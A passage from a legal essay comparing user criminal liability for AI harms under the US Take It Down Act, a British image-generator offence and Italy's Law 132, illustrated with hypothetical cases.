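None of these laws makes users liable for whatever harm follows from using AI. The Take It Down Act comes closest, because Henry can be guilty of causing harm he neither intended nor expected, but only if he knowingly published the picture. Liability is strict only for the consequences of an act that was already wrong, as in the case of Robert Morris and his worm. The Act also requires the court to order restitution after a conviction, so Henry's colleague could receive compensation without bringing a separate civil case.

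The British image-generator offence applies even if no one is harmed, but it has a defence for people who had no cause for suspicion, which makes it closer to Canada's due-diligence rule than to ordinary strict liability.

Italian legislators could not easily go further because, as Picotti explains, Italy's constitution requires criminal responsibility to be personal and to rest on the offender's own culpability. Law 132 follows this principle in its plans for further offences. It gave the government twelve months, with a possible extension of sixty days, to draft intentional or negligent offences for people who fail to adopt safety measures when producing, releasing or professionally using AI. The failure would have to create a concrete danger to life, public or personal safety, or national security. The government must also clarify the rules on criminal responsibility to reflect how much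 control a person actually had over the system.

An offence of this kind could cover David if he tested login pages for a living and the clinic's failure put patients in danger. It would not cover Emma, who took every reasonable precaution.
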